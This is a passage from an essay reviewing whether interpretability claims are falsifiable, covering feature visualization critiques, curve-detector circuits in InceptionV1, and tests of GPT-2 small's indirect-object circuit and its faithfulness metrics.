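That is too sweeping for a test of output units in one network. Also, even a good optimized image might score below 1. Photographs of aeroplanes, for example, share a blue sky as well as wings, and the sky raises r_same. An optimized image without the sky would score lower, even though Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert want optimization to leave such things out. But this can hardly explain a similarity near zero, particularly in the middle layers, where the network should already be responding to parts of objects. The result is a good reason to doubt that these images show how the network usually processes photographs.

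Geirhos and colleagues also found that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary photographs.

Their theoretical result concerns what anyone could learn from a unit's extremes. Consider two units that each receive two pixels, with values between 0 and 1:

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Units f and g both reach their maximum of 1 when the pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when they are black, so their optimized images are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. Someone who has seen only the optimized images can't tell which unit they have. Their safest prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 in both cases.

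Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this for neural networks. For any method of predicting a unit's activations from its extreme images and their activations, there is some unit for which the largest error is at least half the unit's range. Ignoring the images and always guessing the midpoint of the range guarantees an error no larger than that. The extremes are guaranteed to reveal the whole function only if it is very simple, such as a straight line with a single input.

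The theorem shows that optimized images are not guaranteed to be informative, but they may still usually be. It covers every function a network could compute, including many that training on photographs would be unlikely to produce. Borowski and colleagues' participants were right 82% of the time, so real units are more predictable than the worst case, at least for the easiest photographs. The proof also assumes that people see only the maximum and minimum, so it would not apply to someone who had photographs from the whole range of activations.

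### Optimized images as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualization can accept most of these results. *Feature Visualization* uses photographs to check what optimized images suggest, and never proposed replacing them. It says photographs have a big advantage because they let researchers look across the whole spectrum of activations. Among the critics, Geirhos and colleagues take a similar view. They recommend optimized images for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis, and want researchers always to combine them with other methods.

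One version of this defence is that people learn more from both kinds of image together than from either alone. The 2021 experiment counts against this, because the group that saw five photographs and four optimized images was no more accurate than the others. But the participants were online workers who spent a few seconds on each question. A researcher may study one unit for weeks and run new experiments along the way. Researchers did this with curve detectors, and optimized images were only one line of evidence they used.

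A more modest claim is that optimized images suggest hypotheses researchers would otherwise have missed. None of these experiments tested this claim. One could test it by giving two groups of researchers the same units and photographs, giving only one group the optimized images as well, and counting how many of each group's hypotheses survive tests on new photographs. The optimized images should help most when two things, such as wheels and roads, always appear together in the available photographs, because an optimized image might show one without the other. If it showed only wheels, a researcher could then test whether the unit responds to wheels alone by making pictures of wheels without roads.

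## Curve detectors and the first circuits: a case study that invited refutation

In *Zoom In* (March 2020), Olah and colleagues proposed studying image networks neuron by neuron and weight by weight. They knew that people in the field worried about seeming unscientific because so much of their work was qualitative. They replied that claims about small parts of a network can be falsifiable, a standard that Leavitt and Morcos would invoke later that year.

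Their main example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Nearly everyone agreed that image networks detect edges, but many researchers doubted that single neurons detect ears or cars. Curves fall between these cases. Curves are also easy to draw, so researchers can make as many test images as they like.

### Three claims about neural networks

*Zoom In* made three claims:

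1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative and compared them to three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept versions of the first two, but the third, that cells form much like crystals, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state an idea strongly even if it might turn out false.

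The first claim is hard to test as worded because "fundamental" is about as vague as "the foundation" in the weakest of Leavitt and Morcos's four hypotheses. Olah and colleagues also meant the claims partly as advice about how to think about networks, and an observation can't refute advice the way it can refute a statement of fact. But they also made the more definite claim that the typical neuron or direction is understandable, and researchers can count how often that is true. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides for a conference talk, Olah (2020) estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. The team was judging its own understanding, but readers could at least see how many neurons remained unexplained.

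Olah and colleagues said they had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim. They had seen curve detectors in four well-known image networks, and some simple features also appeared in networks trained to recognize places instead of objects.

### Predicting what an edit will do

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that researchers struggle to make progress when their field has no paradigm, a shared view of what to study and how to judge results. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability was such a field. Some researchers wanted to evaluate methods with benchmarks and others with user studies, but both mostly measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues preferred to study a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims about it that could turn out to be false. They wrote that circuits are "very much falsifiable", because someone who understands a circuit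 should be able to predict what will change if they edit its weights.

Suppose a unit receives input from detectors of rising, level and falling lines at three neighbouring positions. Its weights are 2 for a rising line on the left, a level line in the middle and a falling line on the right. They are −2 for a falling line on the left and a rising line on the right, and its other weights are zero. If each detector has an activation of 1 when its line is present, an arch produces 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and a level line produces 2. A valley produces −2 + 2 − 2 = −2, which becomes zero. Someone who understands this circuit would predict that swapping the positive and negative weights at each end will turn the arch detector into a valley detector.

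Part of that prediction is guaranteed by arithmetic, because the activations of the earlier units determine the new total, whatever those units respond to. The prediction can still fail if the units are mislabeled. If the supposed detector of rising lines really responds to fur, the edited unit will not respond to pictures of valleys. An edit therefore tests an interpretation only if the researcher predicts how the network will respond to actual images.

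Olah and colleagues planned such a test for a circuit that recognizes dogs' heads. In their account, the network processes heads facing left and right in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines the two. In his slides, Olah reported that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The test could have counted against the interpretation, because other units might have compensated or accuracy might have fallen equally for animals facing either way. The error rates for animals facing left and the effect of removing other units from the same layer would help show how specific the effect is.

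### Seven arguments for curve detectors

*Zoom In* gives seven arguments that the curve detectors really detect curves. It doesn't list what would have refuted each one, but this is not hard to work out.

| Evidence | Reported result | A result that would have counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | They reliably show curves | They show another shape or object |
| Photographs | Strong activations go with curves at the expected orientation, moderate ones with less perfect curves | Many strong activations occur without curves |
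| Drawn images | The neurons respond strongly to curves near one orientation, but not to straight lines or sharp corners | Lines or corners work just as well |
| Rotated photographs | As one neuron's activation fades, that of the neuron for the next orientation rises | No other neuron takes over |
| Weights leading to the neurons | They amount to a method for detecting curves | The largest weights come from units unrelated to lines or curves |
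| Weights leading from the neurons | Later units for circles, spirals and similar shapes use them | Most of the later units have nothing to do with curves |
| Weights written by hand | Artificial neurons respond much like the real ones | The artificial neurons fail to detect curves |

The drawn images, the rotated photographs and the handwritten weights gave the curve detector claim its clearest chances to fail. A researcher can decide in advance which orientations should activate a neuron, then check whether they do without having to interpret a picture. The optimized images and top photographs are weaker tests because they suggested the label "curve detector" in the first place.

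The two arguments from weights depend on the labels of neighbouring units. If researchers label a later unit a spiral detector partly because curve detectors feed into it, they cannot also count that unit as independent evidence that the earlier neurons detect curves. Olah and colleagues mentioned many smaller weights whose role they did not understand, and accepted that the neurons might also respond to something else, either rarely or more weakly.

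### A close study of one neuron

Later in 2020, Cammarata, Olah and others at OpenAI published a detailed study of ten curve neurons in the layer mixed3b. They had expected to need a week but spent months on it. Much of the work concerned one neuron, number 379, which they called 3b:379. They separated four claims:

- Causality: the neurons respond to curves, and not to something that merely tends to appear with them.
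- Generality: they respond to many kinds of curve, whatever the colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: they have no meaningful second function.
- Family: together they cover all orientations.

The team first tested 3b:379 on ordinary photographs and found that it activates in only 11% of cases. They also took random samples from each part of its range. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in its optimized image, and weak ones came from curves that were too flat or at the wrong angle. Most images near zero contained straight lines or no arcs. The most negative values, which the network replaces with zero, came from curves facing the wrong way.

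Many of the photographs that most strongly activate the neuron show clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To find out, the team multiplied the activation of each unit in the previous layer by its weight and turned the results into a picture. The neuron's total input is the sum of these products, so this method divides it up exactly, unlike many saliency maps. The pictures traced the curved edges in the photographs.

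Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. The labels corresponded well to different levels of activation. Hiding the activations mattered because he could otherwise have found a curve in any image he knew had activated the neuron.

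Still, many images that activated the neuron had not been labelled as curves of either kind. The team looked at pictures showing what had contributed to the activation, saw subtle curves in many of them, and concluded that in these cases the neuron detected curves better than a person could. This may be right, since Cammarata had begun to see afterimages after hundreds of images and found it hard to tell faint curves from illusions. But the explanation also makes it harder for the labels to count against the hypothesis they were supposed to test. The pictures are weak support because they are built from earlier units that respond to lines and curves, so they might suggest a curve where the photograph barely has one. A better check would be to mix these photographs with ones that left the neuron inactive and have several new people label them.

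The team itself raised another problem. Most images labelled as curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all, because strong activations are so rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million image patches activate it strongly, and 900 of these contain a suitable curve. If the neuron is inactive on 890,000 patches and just 1% of them are labelled "curve", that makes 8,900 patches, almost ten times the 900 above. Some would be real curves that the neuron missed and others labelling errors. The team thought that errors and the rarity of curves accounted for at least part of the pattern, so it did not report the share of all curves that the neuron detects.

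Instead, the team weighted each activation by its size. The expected activation is

E[a] = Σ a × p(a),

where p(a) is the share of cases with activation a. If a neuron has an activation of 50 in 10% of cases, 500 in 1%, and zero otherwise, each group contributes 5 to the total of 10, though the strong activations are ten times rarer. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves contributed 55%. The team considered this consistent with a curve detector and attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. But it did not say what percentage would have counted against the hypothesis, and 45% leaves room for a second function. The 55% is better evidence that the neuron mainly detects curves than that it detects nothing else.

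The drawn images give stronger support. Some simple drawings of curves raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. An angle activated the neuron when one of its sides ran in the right direction, and the response grew as the team rounded the corner into an arc, as one would expect of a curve detector.

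These experiments also revealed behaviour that the label doesn't predict. Barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, and the neurons respond to small lines that stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb. The team offered several explanations for this comb effect, such as the spokes of wheels, but did not favour any.

### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

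In the most ambitious test, described in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote the weights of a curve-detecting network from scratch, using the method they had inferred from InceptionV1's weights. Simple edge filters combine into short lines, which combine into longer lines and early curves. A curve detector then has positive weights for the lines and early curves that run along its arc, and negative weights for those that face the other way. A small program filled in about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons in five layers.

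The artificial neurons responded approximately as the real ones did to drawn curves with a range of sizes and orientations, but they handled variations in colour and texture less well. This partial failure suggests that the description captures how the network detects the shape but leaves out much of what makes the detection robust on photographs.

The experiment shows that the method is sufficient to detect drawn curves. Two networks can respond alike but work differently inside, so the claim that InceptionV1 uses this method still depends on evidence from its weights. The two kinds of evidence are much stronger together than either is alone.

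The circuit was also unusually easy to describe. Its neurons are largely rotated copies of one another, so understanding one means understanding most of the others. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the work, estimated that this cut the amount to explain by a factor of about 50. He was impressed, but noted that large language models have billions of weights.

### What the neuron-by-neuron study missed

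The first claim to need revision was *Zoom In*'s statement that the neurons in the family together cover all 360 degrees. The team's own plots for mixed3b showed two large gaps and some smaller ones. The team thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two different orientations, helped to fill them.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found a different answer with a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features in combinations of neurons. Some of its features matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to curves in the gaps. It also split one of the double curve neurons, 3b:359, into two single curve features and one double. Gorton suspected that the remaining double feature was a flaw in the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. The double feature became weaker and the single ones stronger,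 as expected if the double feature was such a flaw. Gorton believed such examples were representative but did not try to show this systematically.

A more radical revision came from Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, with Cammarata among the co-authors. They argue that both the neurons and Gorton's features are fragments of a single continuous structure, an idea for which *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) had already noted some evidence. Their method groups directions into blocks, and one block stayed active for curves of every orientation. They described its activity as a sum of waves:

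m(θ) = Σ_ω (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ)

Here θ is the curve's orientation, and a_ω and b_ω are lists of numbers that give the strength of each wave in the block's different directions. The wave with ω = 1 repeats once per full turn, so it distinguishes a curve from its opposite. The wave with ω = 2 repeats every 180 degrees, so it has the same value for both. Fel and colleagues think this explains why some curve neurons also respond to curves facing the opposite way. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. Because enough waves can describe any pattern, Fel and colleagues compared the result with a random baseline and found it far from random.

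This evidence counts against a literal reading of *Zoom In*'s first claim, in which each feature corresponds to one direction, but it doesn't refute the claim that 3b:379 responds to curves. The strength of the evidence is less clear, because a method that looks for blocks of directions is likely to report blocks. Fel and colleagues also show that blocks describe a network's activity more compactly than single directions do, but they tested this on a different network, DINOv3.

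The idea that networks build complex shapes from curves has fared better in a limited test. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) examined a unit that responds to arcs by removing the weights it did not need to respond to particular images. Arcs at different angles depended on separate parts of the circuit, while arcs of different sizes at the same angle shared a part. As a control, the study randomly split the images for a unit that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders. The two halves led to almost the same circuit, so the method does not find separate circuits for every split of the images.

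### A possible test in the brain

*Zoom In* also mentioned a possible test of the third claim, that similar features form in different networks. If researchers discovered a previously unknown feature in artificial networks and biologists then found it in brains, that discovery would be extremely strong evidence for the claim. Curve detectors can't provide this evidence because scientists had already found them in animals, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) points out. High-low frequency detectors are a better candidate, since Olah and colleagues had not expected to find them. These detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a contrast that often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background.

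*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports neurons in mice that respond to a similar contrast. The team recorded neural activity while mice looked at photographs, trained an artificial network to predict it, and used this network to design varied images that should strongly activate each neuron. The neurons preferred a fine texture, which could shift position, in one part of their visual field and a fixed, smoother pattern in the other. The artificial network might have introduced this two-part pattern, but the neurons responded strongly when the team showed the images to the same mice. An earlier version of the study, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), notes that similar patterns activate some units in artificial networks.

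This result is encouraging for the third claim, but the claim was never at much risk, because *Zoom In* named a result that would support it and none that would refute it. If the mice had lacked such neurons, a defender could have said that other species have them or that mice see too poorly to need them.

### Casper's charge of cherry-picking

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper criticized *Zoom In* and related work for structuring its arguments around selected examples. One complaint was that the optimized images in such papers are much clearer than usual. Casper invited readers to compare the cover picture of *Feature Visualization* with random images from OpenAI Microscope, a public website of optimized images for neurons in many networks. This comparison is itself only an illustration, since it uses a few images from a deep layer of a different network and readers must take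 Casper's word that they are typical. In an experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people did only slightly better on hand-picked units than on random ones, which suggests that the problem may be modest for single units.

Casper's objection to the circuits is more serious. A large network contains a huge number of small groups of connected neurons. Olah and colleagues presented a few that made sense, without correcting for how many they could have chosen from. The later papers that Casper discussed also did not explain their choice of tasks, so readers could not tell whether researchers had tried other tasks and dropped them.

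Suppose a researcher looks through 2,000 groups of neurons in a network where none of the connections mean anything. By coincidence, 1 in 200 looks like a sensible circuit. The researcher can then expect to find 10 convincing circuits, and the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (199/200)^2000,

or more than 99.99%. If a paper shows the best three, readers have no way to tell them from real discoveries. It would help to report the total. Ten convincing circuits out of 2,000 are what coincidence would produce, whereas 400 would need another explanation.

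New tests help even more. Suppose a coincidental circuit has a 1 in 20 chance of passing a test on images that played no part in its selection. Of the 10 false circuits, an average of 0.5 would pass one such test, and about 0.001 would pass three independent ones. Selection is therefore not a strong objection to the curve detectors, because the drawn curves and the handwritten network could have exposed a mistake regardless of how the team chose the detectors.

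Casper called the curve study particularly thorough and thought it left little plausible doubt about how that part of the network worked. He still questioned the value of the result, because detecting curves is a simple task, the analysis took a great deal of expert labour, and it had not helped engineers find faults in AI systems.

How the curve detectors were selected still affects what they imply about other neurons. The team wrote that it had understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, and that a quick look at optimized images and photographs usually reveals a neuron's main function. One well-studied family, chosen partly because it was easy to study, can't establish that this is true of neurons in general. In a survey of the 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers, the team said many had received only a few minutes of attention. But the survey covered all of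 them, including those the team could not easily categorize, and let readers inspect each neuron's 50 strongest connections to the layers before and after it, partly to address worries about cherry-picking.

More recent work often includes a control for selection. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) compared a circuit in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with random circuits of the same size. Neither kind worked well by itself. When the researchers restored the most active 4% of the features outside the real circuit, the model recovered 98% of its original score. With a random circuit, it hardly recovered at all, however many outside features they restored. This shows that not just any circuit of that size would do. But it is a fairly easy test to pass, because the researchers had searched for the real circuit and picked the others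 at random. A harder test would be to run the same search on a task the model cannot do and see how convincing the resulting circuit is.

### Structure too striking to be chance

Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, defend using striking examples. They argue, again citing Kuhn, that a young field can't rely on the methods of a mature one. Physicists comparing theories of gravity know which hypotheses to test, but a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain why the sun shines would have missed the right answer, because nobody had thought of nuclear physics. A young field must first find out which hypotheses are worth testing, and a single number gives little guidance on that.

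They also warn that a precise measurement can be worthless if it doesn't track what researchers care about. In their own work on sparse autoencoders, a new training method looked promising by the usual measures, and they didn't realize this was misleading until they examined the features directly. This is a fair reply to Leavitt and Morcos's demand for quantification, though not to their demand for hypotheses that could fail.

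Olah and Jermyn mainly argue that some patterns are too complex to be noise or an artefact of the method. When Robert Hooke saw cells under a microscope in the 17th century, he had discovered something real, even if he had also looked at things he didn't report. Olah and Jermyn say the same of the weights between curve detectors, and that such findings remain notable "even if they're cherry picked".

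The selection calculation supports Olah and Jermyn up to a point. If the chance that a pattern arises by coincidence is one in a billion instead of 1 in 200, searching 2,000 groups raises the chance of finding one to only about 1 in 500,000. The weights between curve detectors plausibly fall in this range, because they form the shape of the curve and rotate with the neurons' preferred orientation. Their shape also can't come from a particular photograph, and Olah and Jermyn contrast them with saliency maps, which may look structured only because the photograph is.

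But this probability concerns only noise, and ruling out noise does not establish an interpretation. Olah and Jermyn partly concede this when they write of the curve weights that "we could argue over interpretation". Schwann, whose claims *Zoom In* took as its model, was looking at real cells when he misunderstood how they form. *Zoom In* insisted that the neuron for cat faces and car fronts was not responding to some subtle shared feature, but in 2026 Cammarata proposed that it was. The images that activate the neuron had not changed, and no one had ever suggested that they were noise.

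The curve weights can be disputed in the same way. They may connect separate detectors, or they may be parts of the continuous structure that Fel and colleagues describe. Both accounts explain why the weights look so orderly, so inspecting them again will not show which is right. Researchers would need an edit to the network for which the accounts predict different results.

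## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: when tests exist but depend on the analyst's choices

Casper complained that the early circuits papers showed a few circuits that made sense and gave readers little to judge them by. This complaint applies less to the best-studied circuit in a language model, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They proposed three numerical criteria for circuits, applied them to their own, and reported that it failed the hardest test. Other researchers have since tested the same circuit and task in many ways, and their results depend heavily on how they set up the test.

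### How GPT-2 small picks a name

The task is to supply the missing name at the end of a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates and tested GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The correct name scored higher than the other name in 99.3% of them. They measured the gap by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the other. The average was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 (e^3.56) times as likely as the other.

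The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. A head attends to certain earlier positions in the text and carries information from them to the current position. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 heads do most of the computation that identifies the indirect object. They say these heads find the names, rule out the one that appears twice, and output the remaining one, which is a method a person could follow. They sorted the heads into seven classes.

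| Class | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | At the word after the first "John", they record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", they attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", they attend to the word after the first and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the sentence, they pick up these signals and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
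| Name movers | At the end, they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | They lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | They copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, which has no correct answer. They then replaced one head's output with its value from the second run, but only along a chosen route, such as the direct route to the model's output. The logit difference dropped sharply when they did this to any of three heads, which they called name movers. They then patched the routes into the name movers, found four S-inhibition heads, and continued in the same way towards the start of the model.

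"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested the labels it gave to attention heads. If name movers copy whatever name they attend to, their weights should turn any name into a high score for that name. For all three heads, the name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Another experiment tested whether the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on the repeated name itself or its position. Patching in their outputs from sentences with altered positions did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. When the name changed but the position did not, the damage was less than 8%. These heads therefore mainly pass on the position.

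When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%. To check whether other heads had taken over, they repeated the path patching after the removal, found heads that now performed the same function, and added eight of them to the circuit as backups.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model rules out names that appear twice, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. This prediction could easily have failed, but as they acknowledge, someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The result therefore supports the three-step method more than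 the particular list of heads.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when the heads in C run normally and every other head's output is replaced by its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The replacement removes information about which name is which but keeps other information, such as that the next word should be a name.

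Faithfulness requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

The difference was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 3.10 of the model's 3.56, or 87%.

A faithful circuit may still leave out half of the mechanism. If a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either is enough, C₁ alone will be perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when the same heads K are removed from both:

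|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in C.

If someone proposes C₁ as the full explanation, taking K = C₁ shows that it is incomplete. Removing K leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, but the model still does the task with C₂.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the differences were small. They then searched for larger differences by building up K one head at a time, and found some of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and it is hard to say what is missing because these sets mixed heads from several classes.

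Minimality requires every head v to matter in some situation:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large for at least one set K.

The test includes the set K to account for redundancy. In the example with two identical circuits, removing a head from C₁ has no effect until C₂ is also removed. Every head in the indirect-object circuit changed the result by at least 1% of the model's logit difference. The test is lenient because the researcher can pick the most favourable K for each head and 1% is a small change.

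Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete, although the targeted search found similarly large differences for both circuits.

These tests were a clear advance on saliency maps and optimized images. A reader who doubts the circuit can recompute the scores or propose a better circuit, and the tests found real faults. But the criteria had no cut-off for how small the gaps in faithfulness and completeness must be. A faithfulness of 87% could therefore count in the circuit's favour, while a completeness gap as large as the remaining faithfulness gap counted as work still to be done.

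### Working subnetworks in random networks

Showing that part of a network can do a task is weak evidence that the whole network does the task that way. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) demonstrates this with a search method that selected which connections to keep in a large image network with random weights, without changing any weight. The resulting subnetwork classified ImageNet photographs as well as ResNet-34, a somewhat larger, conventionally trained network. The subnetwork can't explain how the full random network recognizes objects, because the full network doesn't recognize them. The ability came from removing selected connections during the search.

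Other networks gave similar results. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) proves that, for any target network, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that is about as accurate. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) found something similar in the transformer, the type of network that language models use. With word representations from a trained model, part of a random one-layer transformer reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one translation benchmark.

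Wang and colleagues' circuit is less open to this objection than the faithfulness score alone would suggest. They chose among 144 heads, which gave them far less freedom than choosing among millions of connections, and they had separate evidence about what many of the heads do. The objection is more serious for later automated methods, which search a model's connections for a set that scores well.

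### One circuit, many scores

The 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit again while varying the method:

- Wang and colleagues replaced the whole output of each head outside the circuit. Replacing only the connections, or edges, outside the circuit gave substantially higher scores.
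- Replacing activations with values from another sentence, instead of an average, gave lower scores.
- Wang and colleagues' circuit specifies where in the sentence each head matters. Ignoring this and treating all positions alike lowered the score.
- Using more sentences to compute the average raised it.

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the correct name more strongly than the whole model's did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit's output favored the wrong name. Miller and colleagues were particularly concerned that the median was well over 100% when they used edges and specific positions, because this version best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit.

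The circuit's score also depends on whether the analyst averages before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores for their circuit too. An average can also look good when the circuit matches the model on neither sentence, as in this example. Miller and colleagues found this problem in practice. Scores for single sentences varied widely, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of per cent.

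These are researcher degrees of freedom, but not all of the choices are arbitrary. Miller and colleagues say that researchers who describe a circuit by its edges should test it by its edges. Other choices change what the test measures. For example, if researchers set a head's output to zero, the circuit has to compute that the next word is a name as well as select which one. Setting the output to an average supplies the first piece of information, so the circuit only has to select between names.

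Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its mechanism was known. One of its connections carries only information about positions in the text. This information is the same for every input, so replacing the connection's value with one from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the model. An earlier study had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit and concluded that three automated search methods made mistakes. Those methods used replacement values, however, and the connection does not belong in the circuit by that standard. When Miller and colleagues corrected the reference circuit and ran all three methods on individual connections, each found the circuit perfectly.

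The number of tests and the choice of interventions also matter. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes reporting such scores with confidence intervals. By its simplest formula, estimating a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 740 randomly chosen tests (ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²)). The interval applies only to the kind of intervention tested. An explanation may hold up when researchers swap a tenth of the internal values at a time but fail when they swap half.

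### Tests that the circuit fails

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, supplied the missing cut-offs. They applied three strict tests to six circuits:

- Equivalence: the circuit should do better than the whole model on about half of the inputs and worse on the other half. They allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be unrelated to how well the whole model does on it.
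- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that was added at random.

Two of the circuits were hard-coded, like the one in Miller and colleagues' example, and passed all three tests. This is reassuring about the tests, because those circuits are known to be correct. In very small models, a circuit for continuing repeated text passed two tests, and one for completing the documentation of computer code passed one. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, as did a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to pick a later year in phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19".

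The failures vary in importance. A circuit whose logit difference was always 1% below the model's would be an excellent approximation, but it would fail the equivalence test completely because it would do worse on every input. Failing the minimality test means that the circuit has some unnecessary edges, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of them with little effect. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that every head matters, since they removed heads instead of edges and allowed for redundancy by removing other heads first.

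A bad circuit could also pass the equivalence and independence tests if the sample is small, because a circuit passes these tests unless the data show a problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

They also compared the circuits with random ones. The indirect-object circuit matched the model more closely than random circuits did, even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. The heads that Wang and colleagues found are clearly important for the task, but the strict tests refute the stronger claim that these heads contain the whole mechanism and nothing else.

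### Several explanations that pass every test

The strict tests assume that there is one correct circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this assumption on networks small enough to list every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A".

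Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to read each unit as a simple logical step, such as "and" or "or", consistently with its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, or 45,543 in total. They also took two candidate methods for computing XOR and looked for units whose activations could be swapped between inputs with exactly the effect each method predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method.

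These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. But the two methods for computing XOR really are different explanations, and both passed the strictest causal test available.

The problem got worse in slightly larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be different, but think that anyone who believes the problem disappears in larger networks should show why.

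This is a different fault from unfalsifiability, because each of these explanations made exact predictions that could have failed, and the tests ruled out many others. But a researcher who stops at the first explanation that passes has no reason to think it is the only one. That matters if the claim is that the network works in one particular way, though Méloux and colleagues point out that it may not matter if the aim is only to predict or control the network.

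### A patch that works by an unused route

In 2023 and 2024, researchers argued over a case of this kind in GPT-2 itself. Wang and colleagues had patched whole heads, but a feature may correspond to a direction across many units. To patch only that direction, a researcher computes

h_patched = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v,

where h is the list of activations on the current input, h′ is the list on another input, and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that such a patch can have the expected effect even if the network never uses that direction.

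Their example is a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input x, the hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit contributes to the output, because the first has no connection to it and the second is always zero.

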